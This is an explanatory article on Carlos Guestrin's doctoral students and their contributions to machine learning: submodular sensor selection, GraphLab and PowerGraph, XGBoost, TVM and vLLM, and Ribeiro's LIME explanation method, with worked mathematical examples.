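# Carlos Guestrin's doctoral students and their influence on machine learning and interpretability

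## Guestrin's group at Carnegie Mellon and Krause's work on what to measure, from 2004

Carlos Guestrin is a professor of computer science at Stanford University who works on machine learning, in which programs infer patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. He grew up in Brazil, earned his doctorate at Stanford in 2003, and has since led research groups at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh (2004–2012), the University of Washington in Seattle (2012–2021) and Stanford (since 2021). He also co-founded Turi, originally called GraphLab, and became a senior director at Apple after Apple bought the company in 2016. In February 2025 he became director of the Stanford AI Lab (Duong, 2025, *Carlos Guestrin named as new Director of the Stanford AI Lab!*), which John McCarthy founded in 1963.

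Five of Guestrin's doctoral students produced work that spread well beyond the group. Andreas Krause worked on choosing what to measure. Joseph Gonzalez, Yucheng Low and Tianqi Chen built software systems for machine learning, including GraphLab and XGBoost. Marco Tulio Ribeiro developed ways to explain and test models.

The evidence for these links is good but spread across several sources. Gonzalez (2012), in *Parallel and Distributed Systems for Probabilistic Reasoning*, and Chen (2019), in *Scalable and Intelligent Learning Systems*, both thank Guestrin as their advisor. Ribeiro (2018), in *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning*, thanks two advisors, Guestrin and Sameer Singh, while the university's record for Correia Ribeiro lists only Guestrin. The source for Low is a biography, Carnegie Mellon University's *Yucheng Low*, and the source for Krause is the Mathematics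 Genealogy Project's *Andreas Krause*. The same project's page on Guestrin, *Carlos Ernesto Guestrin*, is incomplete. It lists only five students and omits Low, Chen and Ribeiro.

| Student | University | Thesis | Year | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreas Krause | Carnegie Mellon | *Optimizing Sensing: Theory and Applications* | 2008 | Professor, ETH Zurich |
| Joseph Gonzalez | Carnegie Mellon | *Parallel and Distributed Systems for Probabilistic Reasoning* | 2012 | Professor, University of California, Berkeley |
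| Yucheng Low | Carnegie Mellon | *GraphLab: A Distributed Abstraction for Large Scale Machine Learning* | 2013 | System design, Hugging Face |
| Marco Tulio Ribeiro | Washington | *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning* | 2018 | Researcher, Google DeepMind |
| Tianqi Chen | Washington | *Scalable and Intelligent Learning Systems* | 2019 | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon; distinguished engineer, NVIDIA |

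### Where to put a limited number of sensors

Krause's thesis is about choosing where to place sensors. Sensors cost money, so an engineer who wants to know the temperature throughout a building, or the state of a city's water, can afford to measure at only a few places. Trying every combination is impractical even for small problems, since there are about ten billion ways to choose 10 locations out of 50.

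A greedy algorithm avoids the search by adding one sensor at a time, always the one with the largest immediate gain. *The Information Wrangler*, a 2008 profile of Guestrin in *Popular Science*, described the procedure as ranking all the locations, taking the best, re-ranking the others given that choice, and stopping when another sensor would cost more than its data are worth. For 10 sensors and 50 locations, this takes at most 455 evaluations. However, a choice that looks best now may turn out badly later, and greedy algorithms fail this way on many problems.

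They cannot fail badly when the measure of value is submodular, which is the mathematical name for diminishing returns. Let F(A) be the value of a set of sensors A. F is submodular if, for every set A that lies inside a larger set B, and every sensor x outside B,

F(A ∪ {x}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {x}) − F(B).

In words, a new sensor adds at least as much to the smaller set as to the larger one. Suppose also that F is monotone (an extra sensor never lowers the value), that the empty set has value zero, and that the only constraint is a fixed number of sensors, k. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that, under these conditions, the greedy algorithm reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

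At any stage, adding all k sensors of the best set would close the gap between the current value and the optimum. By diminishing returns, at least one of those sensors would close at least 1/k of the gap on its own, and the greedy choice does at least as well. So each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, and k steps leave at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap, which is less than 1/e of it.

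For example, the task might be to choose two of the sets {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {2,3,4,5} that together cover as many numbers as possible. The greedy algorithm starts with {2,3,4,5} because it covers four numbers. Either of the other sets then adds only one, for a total of 5. The best choice is {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, which covers all 6. The greedy algorithm therefore reaches 83% of the optimum, above the 75% guaranteed for two choices.

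All of this was known when Krause arrived at Carnegie Mellon. He and Guestrin showed that information often behaves this way. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012), first presented in 2005, considers networks of uncertain quantities in which observing one changes the probabilities of others. They gave an efficient randomised algorithm that reaches 1 − 1/e − ε of the optimum with high probability, where the user can make the error ε as small as desired by drawing more samples. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better constant than 1 − 1/e unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

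The proof requires that the observations be independent of one another once the hidden quantities are known. Without this condition, a second observation can add more information than the first. Suppose the hidden quantity is whether two fair coins match. Looking at one coin reveals nothing about whether they match, so a greedy algorithm has no reason to look at it, even though looking at both would give the answer.

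### Temperature, rain, water and blogs

*Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* (Krause, Singh and Guestrin, 2008) is the fullest treatment of sensor placement. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that treats the values at all locations as jointly normal, with covariances that describe how values at different locations vary together. Given some readings, it gives a prediction and a variance for every other location. The variance depends on where the sensors are but not on their readings, so an engineer can compare placements before installing anything.

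Engineers already had several rules for this. Some treated each sensor as covering a disk of fixed radius. Others put sensors where the model had the highest entropy, meaning the greatest remaining uncertainty, or used classical criteria from the design of experiments. The entropy rule has a known defect: it pushes sensors apart and therefore towards the edges of the area, where much of what a sensor could tell concerns places outside it. Krause and colleagues instead maximised the mutual information between the chosen locations and all the others, which is the amount by which the sensors reduce uncertainty about the places without sensors. Their greedy step picks the location y with the largest ratio

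variance of y given the chosen sensors ÷ variance of y given the other unchosen locations.

A large numerator means that the present sensors predict y poorly. A small denominator means that y is closely tied to the places that will remain unmeasured, so a sensor at y is informative about them. The ratio therefore rules out the isolated corner that the entropy rule favours.

Mutual information is not monotone, however. It falls back to zero when every location has a sensor, because there is nothing left to predict. The paper proves that the function is nearly monotone as long as the sensors are few and the grid of candidate locations is fine enough. The guarantee then becomes (1 − 1/e)(OPT − kε), where OPT is the best value and ε shrinks as the grid gets finer.

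They tested the method on temperatures from 54 sensors at Intel's research laboratory in Berkeley and on daily rainfall in 167 regions of Washington and Oregon between 1949 and 1994. Sensors placed by mutual information generally gave more accurate predictions for unmeasured locations than sensors placed by entropy. Both temperature and rainfall vary fairly smoothly over space, and Gaussian processes work best on such data, so the experiments are weaker evidence that the method works for phenomena with sharp boundaries.

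In 2007, Krause, Guestrin and three co-authors applied sensor selection to a chair that recognises ten sitting postures. Their design reached 81% accuracy with about $100 of sensors, compared with 82% for an earlier design that used about $6,000 of sensors.

In the same year, the approach was extended from smooth fields to networks in *Cost-effective Outbreak Detection in Networks* (2007), by Jure Leskovec, Krause, Guestrin, Christos Faloutsos, Jeanne VanBriesen and Natalie Glance. *Optimizing Sensing*, Krause and Guestrin's overview for a general computing audience, draws on this research to compare two problems: where to place sensors to detect contaminated drinking water quickly, and which blogs to read to catch the biggest stories.

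In both cases something spreads through a network, and the damage grows until a sensor, or a blog on the reading list, picks it up. Leskovec and colleagues scored a selection by the damage it avoids, averaged over many outbreaks. Only the earliest detection of each outbreak counts, so an extra sensor helps only when it detects an outbreak sooner than the existing ones, and the more sensors there are, the less time it can save. This makes the score submodular, whether it is based on outbreaks detected, time to detection or people affected.

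The water data came from simulations of a network with 12,527 junctions and 3.6 million contamination scenarios. The blog data covered 45,000 blogs and 10.5 million posts from 2006. At this size even the greedy algorithm is slow, because it re-evaluates every candidate after each choice. Lazy evaluation, an idea from the 1970s, avoids most of that work. Since gains can only shrink as the set grows, a candidate's gain from an earlier round is an upper limit on its gain now. Suppose the old gains of the leading candidates are 10, 6 and 5. The algorithm recomputes only the first. If that gain has fallen to 7, it is still higher than the others' upper limits, so the algorithm selects that candidate without recomputing the rest. For a selection of 100 blogs, this cut the running time from 4.5 hours to 23 seconds, a factor of about 700, with the same answer.

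Submodularity also let them bound how far a selection was from the optimum. When choosing k items, the optimum is no higher than the value of any selection plus the k largest gains available from adding a single item to it. For the 100 blogs, this showed that the greedy selection was at most about 14% away from the optimum, a much tighter bound than the general guarantee of at least 63% of the optimum. The selections also beat simple rules, such as choosing the blogs with the most posts or links, or the junctions that serve the most people.

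When the time needed to read a blog is proportional to its number of posts, always picking the blog with the largest gain per unit of time can do arbitrarily badly. The researchers ran this rule alongside the ordinary greedy rule and kept the better result, which guarantees at least half of 63% of the best possible value. Under this measure of reading time, the algorithm favoured small blogs that had happened to join a few big stories, and those blogs did poorly on later data. The guarantee doesn't cover this weakness, because it concerns only how well the algorithm optimises F, which was calculated from past data. Restricting the choice to blogs with at least one post a day largely fixed the problem.

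It is unclear how much of this work to credit to Guestrin's group. Leskovec was a doctoral student of Faloutsos, and *Ph.D. Dissertations, Carnegie Mellon University* (2026) includes his 2008 thesis on large networks. But the submodular methods are recognisably those of Krause and Guestrin's earlier papers. They reappear in the group's later work on interpretability, where Ribeiro's explanation method LIME uses submodular selection to choose which explanations to show a person.

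### Krause after Carnegie Mellon

Krause became an assistant professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 2009 and moved to ETH Zurich in 2011. Some of his work there continued from his thesis. A sensor placement is fixed in advance, but other plans depend on what is learned along the way, as when a doctor sees the result of one test before choosing the next. In *Adaptive Submodularity* (2011), Daniel Golovin and Krause defined diminishing returns for these adaptive plans and showed that, under their definition, a greedy policy keeps the 1 − 1/e guarantee.

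The other line began with new collaborators and a different aim. Niranjan Srinivas, Krause, Sham Kakade and Matthias Seeger, in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2010), wanted to find the best setting of some unknown function, such as the yield of a chemical process, when each trial is expensive and noisy. Here learning about the function is only a means. An experimenter who always tries the setting that looks best may never discover a better one, and an experimenter who always tries the least familiar setting wastes trials on bad ones. Their rule, GP-UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), chooses the next trial as

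x_t = the x that maximises μ(x) + √β_t · σ(x),

where μ(x) is the model's current prediction for setting x, σ(x) is the standard deviation of that prediction, and β_t sets how much uncertainty counts in a setting's favour. A setting can win because it looks good or because little is known about it. If it disappoints, its σ shrinks and the rule moves on.

The authors measured performance by regret, the total shortfall against always using the best setting. They proved that after T trials it grows roughly as √(T · β_T · γ_T), where γ_T is the most information that any T trials could yield about the function. For common models γ_T grows slowly enough that the average regret per trial tends to zero. Information gain is submodular in this model, so the greedy guarantee can be used to bound γ_T without searching through every possible set of trials. Guestrin is not an author, but the proof uses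 this tool from Krause's thesis work at Carnegie Mellon.

In experiments on temperature data from the Berkeley laboratory and speeds from 357 traffic sensors on a Californian highway, GP-UCB did only about as well as expected improvement, an older rule without such a guarantee. The researchers had to reduce β_t to a fifth of its theoretical value to get good results, which suggests that the theory is too cautious for practice. Still, the paper won the 2020 Test of Time award of the International Conference on Machine Learning, a year after the outbreak paper won the equivalent award in data mining. ETH Zurich's *Mastermind of active machine learning* (2021), written when the university awarded Krause its Rössler Prize, describes the method as the first proven, "based on certain assumptions", to handle this trade-off effectively in complex applications.

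Those assumptions matter more when a bad trial can do damage, such as when a drone testing new control settings could crash. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), by Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos, Joel Burdick and Krause, introduced an algorithm for such cases called SafeOpt. It starts from a few settings that the operator knows to be safe, and tries a new one only if the lower end of the model's confidence interval is above a safety threshold. Among the permitted settings that could be the best or could enlarge the safe region, it tests the one whose value is most uncertain. With high probability it never falls below the threshold, if the function is as smooth as the model assumes. If the engineer overestimates the smoothness, the guarantee no longer holds, and the data gathered inside the safe region may not reveal the mistake in time.

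More recent work applies the thesis's original concern to language models. Jonas Hübotter, Sascha Bongni, Ido Hakimi and Krause, in *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2025), studied models that briefly train on a few relevant texts before answering each prompt. The usual method picks the texts most similar to the prompt, but these often repeat one another. Their method, SIFT, picks texts that together most reduce uncertainty about the response. A near-copy of a text already chosen therefore adds little, much as a second thermometer beside the first would under the reasoning of the 2008 sensor paper. On the Pile, a large collection of English text, SIFT consistently outperformed selection by similarity, with little extra computation.

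Krause's public roles owe little to his thesis. He served on the United Nations High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose 39 members published *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024. Their recommendations included an international scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. The report is a collective text, so it is weak evidence of Krause's own views. He also co-founded LatticeFlow, according to INSAIT's *Prof. Andreas Krause*. The company grew out of ETH Zurich and checks AI systems for reliability and compliance. Its best-known contribution to governance is probably COMPL-AI, a 2024 test suite for language models that translates requirements of the European Union's AI Act into technical benchmarks. LatticeFlow built it with ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, and Krause is not one of its authors.

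On the dangers of AI, ETH Zurich reports that Krause considers it essential for algorithms to be reliable, explainable and traceable, and for their decisions to be fair to the people they affect. This position concerns the quality of systems in use and implies no particular view on catastrophic risk.

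## The learning systems of Low, Gonzalez and Chen, from 2009

While Krause studied which data to collect, other students in Guestrin's group had more data than their programs could process in a reasonable time. In 2009 Gonzalez, Low and Guestrin published a parallel version of belief propagation, an algorithm that estimates uncertain quantities in a network by passing messages between neighbours until the estimates settle. Choosing carefully which messages to compute first made it much faster. But the program ran only this algorithm, and anyone who wanted to run a different one on many processors had to solve the same problems again, such as how to stop two processors from overwriting each other's results. Low, Gonzalez, Guestrin and three co-authors built GraphLab so that programmers would not have to solve these problems for each new algorithm.

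### GraphLab and PageRank

At the time, people usually processed large datasets with MapReduce, a programming model from Google, or its free implementation, Hadoop. The map step processes each item separately, for instance by counting the words on each web page, and the reduce step combines the results. Since no item depends on another, many machines can share the work.

Many learning algorithms keep an estimate for every item, revise it using the estimates of related items, and repeat until little changes. Low, Bickson and colleagues pointed out in *GraphLab* (2010) that MapReduce cannot directly express either the dependencies between items or the repetition. A programmer has to launch a new job for every round, which in Hadoop means copying a lot of data. Each round also processes every item, including those whose estimates have settled.

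Low, Bickson and colleagues (2012), in *Distributed GraphLab*, explained their alternative with PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised to rank web pages. The rank of a page v is

R(v) = α/n + (1 − α) · Σ w(u,v) · R(u),

where the sum runs over all pages u that link to v. Here n is the number of pages, w(u,v) is the weight of the link from u to v, and α is the probability that a reader jumps to a random page instead of following a link. Ranks depend on other ranks, so a program starts from a guess and applies the formula until the ranks barely move.

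GraphLab stores the problem as a data graph. For PageRank, each page is a vertex that holds its current rank, and each link is an edge that holds its weight. The user writes an update function, which runs on one vertex at a time and can access only that vertex's scope, which consists of the vertex, its edges and its neighbours. The PageRank update recomputes the page's rank from its neighbours' ranks. If the rank has changed by more than a set threshold, the function also returns a list of neighbours to update.

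The scheduler keeps the set of vertices waiting for an update. It takes one out, runs the update function on it, adds any vertices that the function returns, and stops when the set is empty. Suppose α is 0.15, the threshold is 0.01, and a page's rank rises by 0.1. If that page links to a second page with weight 0.5, the second page's rank rises by 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0425. This is above the threshold, so the second page's neighbours are scheduled too. If the link to one of them has weight 0.1, that neighbour's rank rises by only 0.0036, and the change spreads no further along that path. When the researchers ran PageRank this way, most pages needed a single update and only about 3% needed more than ten.

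Several processors can work through the scheduler's set at once, but one of them might then read a rank while another is changing it. GraphLab offers three consistency rules to control this:

- Full consistency gives an update sole use of its whole scope, so two simultaneous updates cannot even share a neighbour.
- Edge consistency gives it sole use of its own vertex and edges, and lets it read its neighbours but not change them. Any two pages without a link between them can then run together, and PageRank needs nothing stricter.
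- Vertex consistency protects only the vertex itself, so all vertices can run at once.

If the consistency rule is strict enough for the algorithm, a parallel run gives a result that could also have come from running the updates one at a time in some order, so a programmer can reason about the algorithm as if it ran on one processor. GraphLab can enforce edge consistency with locks. It can also colour the graph so that no two neighbours share a colour, then update one colour at a time.

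How much this protection matters depends on the algorithm. A standard recommendation method became unstable without it on Netflix film ratings. But in experiments in 2010, Low and colleagues found that a method for fitting linear models still converged under the weakest rule, with only 0.5% higher loss. They could not explain why.

The 2012 tests compared GraphLab with Hadoop on tasks other than PageRank, using up to 64 rented Amazon machines with 512 processors in total. GraphLab was 40 to 60 times as fast at predicting Netflix ratings. For sorting noun phrases into types such as foods and religions, Low and colleagues report a speedup of 20 to 30 times in their text, but their chart's caption gives about 80 times on few machines and 30 on many. Much of GraphLab's advantage came from copying less data. In every round, the Hadoop version sent out 100 copies of the same data for a user who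 had rated 100 films, whereas GraphLab sent at most one copy to each machine that needed it.

These ratios somewhat overstate GraphLab's advantage, because Hadoop also lost time to its Java code and job scheduling, which have little to do with the MapReduce model, and GraphLab held everything in memory. A harder test was a program written by hand in MPI, a lower-level standard for passing messages between machines. GraphLab was slightly faster than the MPI program on Netflix but clearly slower on noun phrases, where GraphLab ran only three times as fast on 16 times as many machines. Its main advantage over MPI was that it needed much less code to reach similar speed.

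### PowerGraph, GraphChi and Turi

GraphLab worked less well on social networks and the web, where a few vertices have very many connections. In Twitter's network, 1% of the accounts had nearly half of the links. GraphLab assigned each vertex to one machine, so the machine with a celebrity's account had far more work than the others. Such networks are also hard to divide without separating linked vertices. Random assignment to p machines puts the two ends of a link on different machines with probability 1 − 1/p, which is 98% for 64 machines.

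*PowerGraph* (Gonzalez, Low and colleagues, 2012) instead assigns links to machines, so a vertex can span several machines. One machine keeps the master copy of the vertex and the others keep mirrors. For PageRank, each machine adds up the contributions from the incoming links it stores and sends the master one partial sum (gather). The master computes the new rank (apply) and sends it to the mirrors, which notify the neighbours if necessary (scatter). If a page has a million incoming links spread over eight machines, the machines therefore exchange only seven partial sums and seven replies. The method requires contributions that can be combined in any order and grouping, which is true of PageRank but not of every algorithm.

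PowerGraph ran one round of PageRank on Twitter's network in 3.6 seconds. Published figures for similar networks were 198 seconds for Hadoop and 97.4 seconds for Spark, a newer system from Berkeley that keeps data in memory. But PowerGraph had 512 processor cores and Spark only 100. Gonzalez and colleagues estimated that PowerGraph was three to eight times as fast as Spark with a comparable number of cores.

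Another of Guestrin's doctoral students, Aapo Kyrola, worked on processing large graphs without a cluster. *GraphChi* (Kyrola, Blelloch and Guestrin, 2012) describes a system that does this from the hard drive of one PC. Random access to a drive is slow, so Kyrola designed a method that reads the data in a less random order. According to KDnuggets' *GraphChi* (2012), Guestrin reported that a Mac Mini analysed Twitter's 2010 network, with 1.2 billion connections, in 59 minutes, compared with 400 minutes for an earlier system on about 1,000 computers. GraphChi took 158 seconds for a round of PageRank, about 44 times as long as PowerGraph, but PowerGraph used 64 machines.

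In 2013 Low, Gonzalez and Guestrin turned the project into a company, with Guestrin as chief executive and Low as chief architect. The company was called GraphLab, then Dato, and finally Turi, after a trademark dispute with a backup company named Datto. By then it sold general tools for tasks such as predicting which customers would leave, and much of Low's work was on handling large tables on a single machine. Apple bought it in August 2016 for about $200 million, according to press reports summarised in *Apple Buys a Machine-Learning Startup For a Reported $200 Million* (Meyer, 2016). Apple gave VentureBeat only its standard statement that it does not discuss the purpose of such purchases. Low stayed on to work on Apple's internal machine-learning platform.

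Gonzalez had meanwhile moved to Berkeley, where he created GraphX, which brought graph processing to Spark. Guestrin did not co-author the GraphX paper. In 2023 the database conference VLDB gave the GraphLab work its test-of-time award, and Gonzalez and Low looked back on the project in their award talk, *The Story of GraphLab* (2023).

### XGBoost

Chen's best-known system works with tables in which each row is a case, such as an insurance customer, and each column is a fact about it. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the columns, and each branch ends in a leaf, which holds a number. Gradient-boosted trees add up the numbers from many small trees, each built to correct the earlier trees' errors. Statisticians developed the method around 2000, and *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) made it much faster and adjusted the mathematics slightly.

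XGBoost looks for the trees that minimise

Σ l(ŷ_i, y_i) + Σ [γT + ½λ‖w‖²].

The first sum adds up the loss l over the rows, where l measures how far the prediction ŷ_i is from the true value y_i. The second sum penalises the complexity of the trees, where T is the number of leaves in a tree and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in its leaves. The user sets γ, the penalty for each extra leaf, and λ, which keeps the numbers in the leaves close to zero. Without the penalty, the trees could fit patterns that occur only by chance in the training data.

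Trying every possible tree is out of the question, so XGBoost builds each one greedily, splitting one leaf at a time. For each row it calculates g, the slope of the loss at the current prediction, and h, the rate at which that slope changes. Let G_L and H_L be the sums of g and h over the rows that a split would send left, and G_R and H_R the sums over the rows that it would send right. The gain from the split is

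½[G_L²/(H_L+λ) + G_R²/(H_R+λ) − (G_L+G_R)²/(H_L+H_R+λ)] − γ.

The first two terms are the scores of the new leaves, the third is the score of the old leaf, and γ is the penalty for adding a leaf. The best value for any leaf is −G/(H+λ).

Take G_L = −4, H_L = 2, G_R = 6, H_R = 3, λ = 1 and γ = 0. If the loss is half the squared error, g is the prediction minus the true value and h is 1. The left group then has two rows whose predictions are too low by 2 on average, and the right group has three rows whose predictions are too high by 2 on average. The gain is

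½[16/3 + 36/4 − 4/6] = ½[5.33 + 9 − 0.67] ≈ 6.83.

The left leaf gets 4/3 ≈ 1.33 and the right leaf gets −6/4 = −1.5. Both are smaller in magnitude than the full correction of 2 because λ shrinks them towards zero. Without the split, the opposite errors would largely cancel, and all five rows would share a correction of −0.33. If γ were 7, the gain would be negative and the split would not be worth making.

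When a row lacks the value that a split tests, XGBoost sends it in a default direction learned from the data. For every candidate split, it calculates the gain twice, once with all such rows on the left and once with all of them on the right, and keeps the better direction. Suppose the example also has some rows with a missing value, for which g sums to 3 and h to 2. Sending them right gives a gain of about 7.85, and sending them left about 3.04, so they go right by default. The algorithm visits only the entries that are present, which saves time on tables that are mostly empty. On one such table of insurance claims, it ran more than 50 times as fast as a version that visited every entry.

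Most of the paper is about this kind of engineering. XGBoost sorts each column once and reuses the order for every tree, and it can work from disk when the data do not fit in memory. On a million simulated particle collisions, it took 0.68 seconds per tree, while scikit-learn, a popular Python library, took 28.5 seconds and was practically as accurate. On a search-ranking task, XGBoost took 0.83 seconds per tree, compared with 2.58 for the best earlier system, though its ranking was very slightly worse. It also handled 1.7 billion rows of advertising data on four machines.

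Of the 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published in 2015, Chen and Guestrin counted 17 that used XGBoost and 11 that used deep neural networks. XGBoost models contain hundreds of trees, too many for a person to read, which is one reason the group's later work on explanation attracted interest.

Neural networks have since caught up with boosted trees on many tabular datasets. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets, almost all with between 500 and 250,000 training rows. Boosted trees remained strong, but the best neural networks equalled or beat them when the researchers tuned each model and combined several versions of it. Tabular foundation models did best on small datasets. These are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, which can then make predictions from a new table given as input, without further training.

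As of 2026, which kind of model performs best depends on the size and structure of the table. *Beyond IID* (2026) covers 11 models and 142 datasets, including grouped data, where the model must make predictions for groups that are not in the training data, such as a new hospital. Foundation models matched or beat the others on most kinds of data up to 100,000 rows. Boosted trees and ordinary neural networks still did better on grouped data and on larger tables.

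However, that study tested version 2.6 of the foundation model TabPFN, and only up to 100,000 rows. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the model's successor beat boosted trees on a benchmark of 13 datasets with 100,000 to a million rows, even after the trees were tuned for eight hours. The benchmark is small and comes from the model's own developers, so it weakens the case for trees on large tables but does not settle the question, and it does not change the result for grouped data. "Boosted trees" in these comparisons also includes two later rivals of XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, and the best tree model on a given dataset may be one of those.

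### Later systems: MXNet, TVM, vLLM and Xet

Chen also released MXNet, a framework for building and training neural networks, in 2015 with nine co-authors, who did not include Guestrin. Amazon adopted it as its preferred framework the following year. PyTorch and TensorFlow became more widely used, and the Apache Software Foundation retired MXNet in 2023.

In 2018, Chen, Thierry Moreau and colleagues, including Guestrin, published TVM, a compiler that turns a neural network into machine code for a particular chip. The same matrix multiplication can run many times faster or slower depending on how the code orders its loops and uses memory, and engineers used to work out the fast versions by hand for every chip. TVM generates candidate programs and times some of them on the real chip. It then fits a model to the timings, by default with XGBoost, and uses the predictions to choose which candidates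 to time next. The resulting code ran 1.2 to 3.8 times as fast as existing frameworks with hand-tuned libraries.

Chen co-founded OctoML to sell services based on TVM, and NVIDIA bought the company in 2024. PyTorch introduced its own compiler in 2023, so TVM has not become the standard compiler for most developers. TVM continues as an Apache project, and Chen's recent work uses parts of it for language models. MLC LLM compiles language models for phones and web browsers, and TVM FFI, from 2025, lets code from different compilers and frameworks work together. Guestrin's only connection to these later projects is that he advised Chen's doctorate.

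vLLM came out of Berkeley in 2023. Woosuk Kwon, Zhuohan Li and colleagues wrote the paper. Gonzalez was one of the senior authors, and Guestrin was not involved. When a language model writes a reply, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) so far. Earlier systems reserved one continuous stretch of memory for the longest reply a user might get, and as little as 20% of that memory held useful data. vLLM divides the memory into small blocks, by default of 16 tokens, and assigns them as the reply grows. A table records where each block is, as operating systems do with pages of memory. Two replies to the same prompt can also share the prompt's blocks until they diverge. These changes fit more requests in memory at once, so vLLM could serve two to four times as many as the leading systems of the time without longer delays. It is now one of the most widely used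 open-source programs for running language models. The PyTorch Foundation has hosted it since 2025, and in January 2026 several of its creators launched a company, Inferact, to develop it further. Gonzalez's group at Berkeley also helped to create Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of rival models.

After leaving Apple, Low co-founded XetHub. Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models and datasets, bought the company in 2024. Hugging Face had stored a complete new copy of a file whenever someone changed any part of it, which is wasteful for models of many gigabytes. Low's system, Xet, cuts files into chunks of about 64 kilobytes and stores each distinct chunk once. It chooses where to cut based on the file's content, so inserting a line near the start changes only the chunks around that line. If the cuts were at fixed distances, the insertion would shift the contents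 of every later chunk, and they would all have to be stored again. Hugging Face made Xet the default for new users in May 2025 and has since moved its existing files over. Guestrin had no part in the published work on Xet, although Low's interest in making one machine handle very large data goes back to Turi.

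## Ribeiro's explanations of single predictions, from 2016

A model built with XGBoost or a large neural network may predict well without its users understanding why it makes a particular prediction. Ribeiro distinguishes between deciding whether to act on a single prediction, as a doctor might, and deciding whether to deploy the model at all.

High accuracy on test data settles neither, because test data often share the flaws of the training data. In *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*, a 2016 interview on the podcast Data Skeptic, Ribeiro described a well-known collection of newsgroup posts from the 1990s. One task is to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The name of one frequent poster, Keith, appears in 12% of the atheism posts, and nobody called Keith posted on Christianity. A model can therefore score well on this collection by looking for "Keith", but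 that rule would be useless anywhere else.

The usual way to make predictions understandable was to use only models simple enough to read, such as short decision trees. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued for explaining models using only their inputs and outputs. Developers can then choose the most accurate model, replace it later without teaching users a new kind of explanation, and compare very different models in the same terms. The explanation can also refer to words even if the model works with lists of numbers that readers can't interpret.

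They acknowledged several drawbacks. The explanations are approximations, which may be unacceptable where the law requires exact reasons. Explanations of different predictions can seem to conflict, since a complex model may treat the same word differently in different contexts. Correcting a model through such explanations is also harder than editing one whose parts are readable. The thesis adds that each explanation requires running the model many times.

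### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, put the argument into practice with LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply enough near one input for a small linear model to imitate it there. To explain how a model classified a text, LIME takes four steps:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the text by deleting words at random.
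2. It runs the model on each copy and records the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from the presence or absence of a few words.

For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. In general terms, the explanation of an input x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

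Here f is the model, and f(x) is usually the probability that it gives to some class. G is a family of readable models, and g is one of them. The function π_x gives the weight of each altered copy, L measures how badly g imitates f on the weighted copies, and Ω(g) measures how complex g is. For linear explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues used

L = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π_x(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²).

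The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ records which words each copy keeps. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω is infinite for any explanation with more than K words, so an explanation can use at most K. Trying every set of K words would take too long, so LIME selects the words with Lasso, a regression method that sets most weights to zero, and then fits the selected words' weights by least squares.

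This example uses the two-word review "not bad" and invented numbers. The model outputs the probability that a review is positive, and D is the number of deleted words.

| Version | Model's output | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.8 | 1 |
| not | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| bad | 0.1 | 1/2 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 1/16 |

The best linear fit, including a constant, is −0.03 + 0.6 for "not" + 0.2 for "bad". It gives 0.77 for the full review, close to the model's 0.8. It is far off for the empty text, but that version has little weight in the fit. "Bad" gets a positive weight because deleting it from "not bad" lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.5, even though the model does not generally treat "bad" as praise.

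To check whether LIME finds the words a model uses, Ribeiro tested it on simple models that used at most ten words per text, so that the right answer was known. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words, while an earlier method that imitates the whole model at once recovered between 61% and 81%. However, LIME cannot explain some behaviour. For example, greying out patches of a photograph cannot reveal that a model labels it "retro" because of its sepia tone.

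### Choosing which explanations to show

One explanation is not enough to judge a whole model, and users don't have time to read thousands. LIME's companion algorithm, submodular pick, chooses a few explanations that together cover the most important words. It builds a table W with a row for each text and a column for each word, where W_ij is the absolute value of word j's weight in the explanation of text i. The importance of a word is the square root of its column's sum. The value of a selection is the total importance of the words that appear in the selected explanations, counting each word once.

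Showing a word a second time adds nothing, so this value is submodular, and the greedy algorithm reaches at least 63% of the optimum, as in Krause's sensor placements. Ribeiro gives an example with five documents and five words, f1 to f5, of which f2 is the most important. When allowed two explanations, the algorithm selects documents 2 and 5. Document 3 would add nothing after document 2, which already contains its words, f2 and f3. Document 5 contains only new words, and the two selected documents together cover every word except f1.

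Ribeiro tested both methods on the newsgroup posts by asking crowd workers with no training in machine learning to choose between two classifiers. The first was 94.0% accurate on test posts but only 57.3% accurate on a fresh set of web pages about atheism and Christianity. The second, trained after the researchers had removed many misleading words such as names, scored 88.6% and 69.0% respectively. Anyone going by the test posts would pick the worse one. After seeing explanations for six documents, 89% of the workers who had LIME with submodular pick chose the better classifier. With a simpler explanation method and randomly chosen documents, 68% did. Every group saw explanations of some kind, so the study doesn't show how well people would choose without any.

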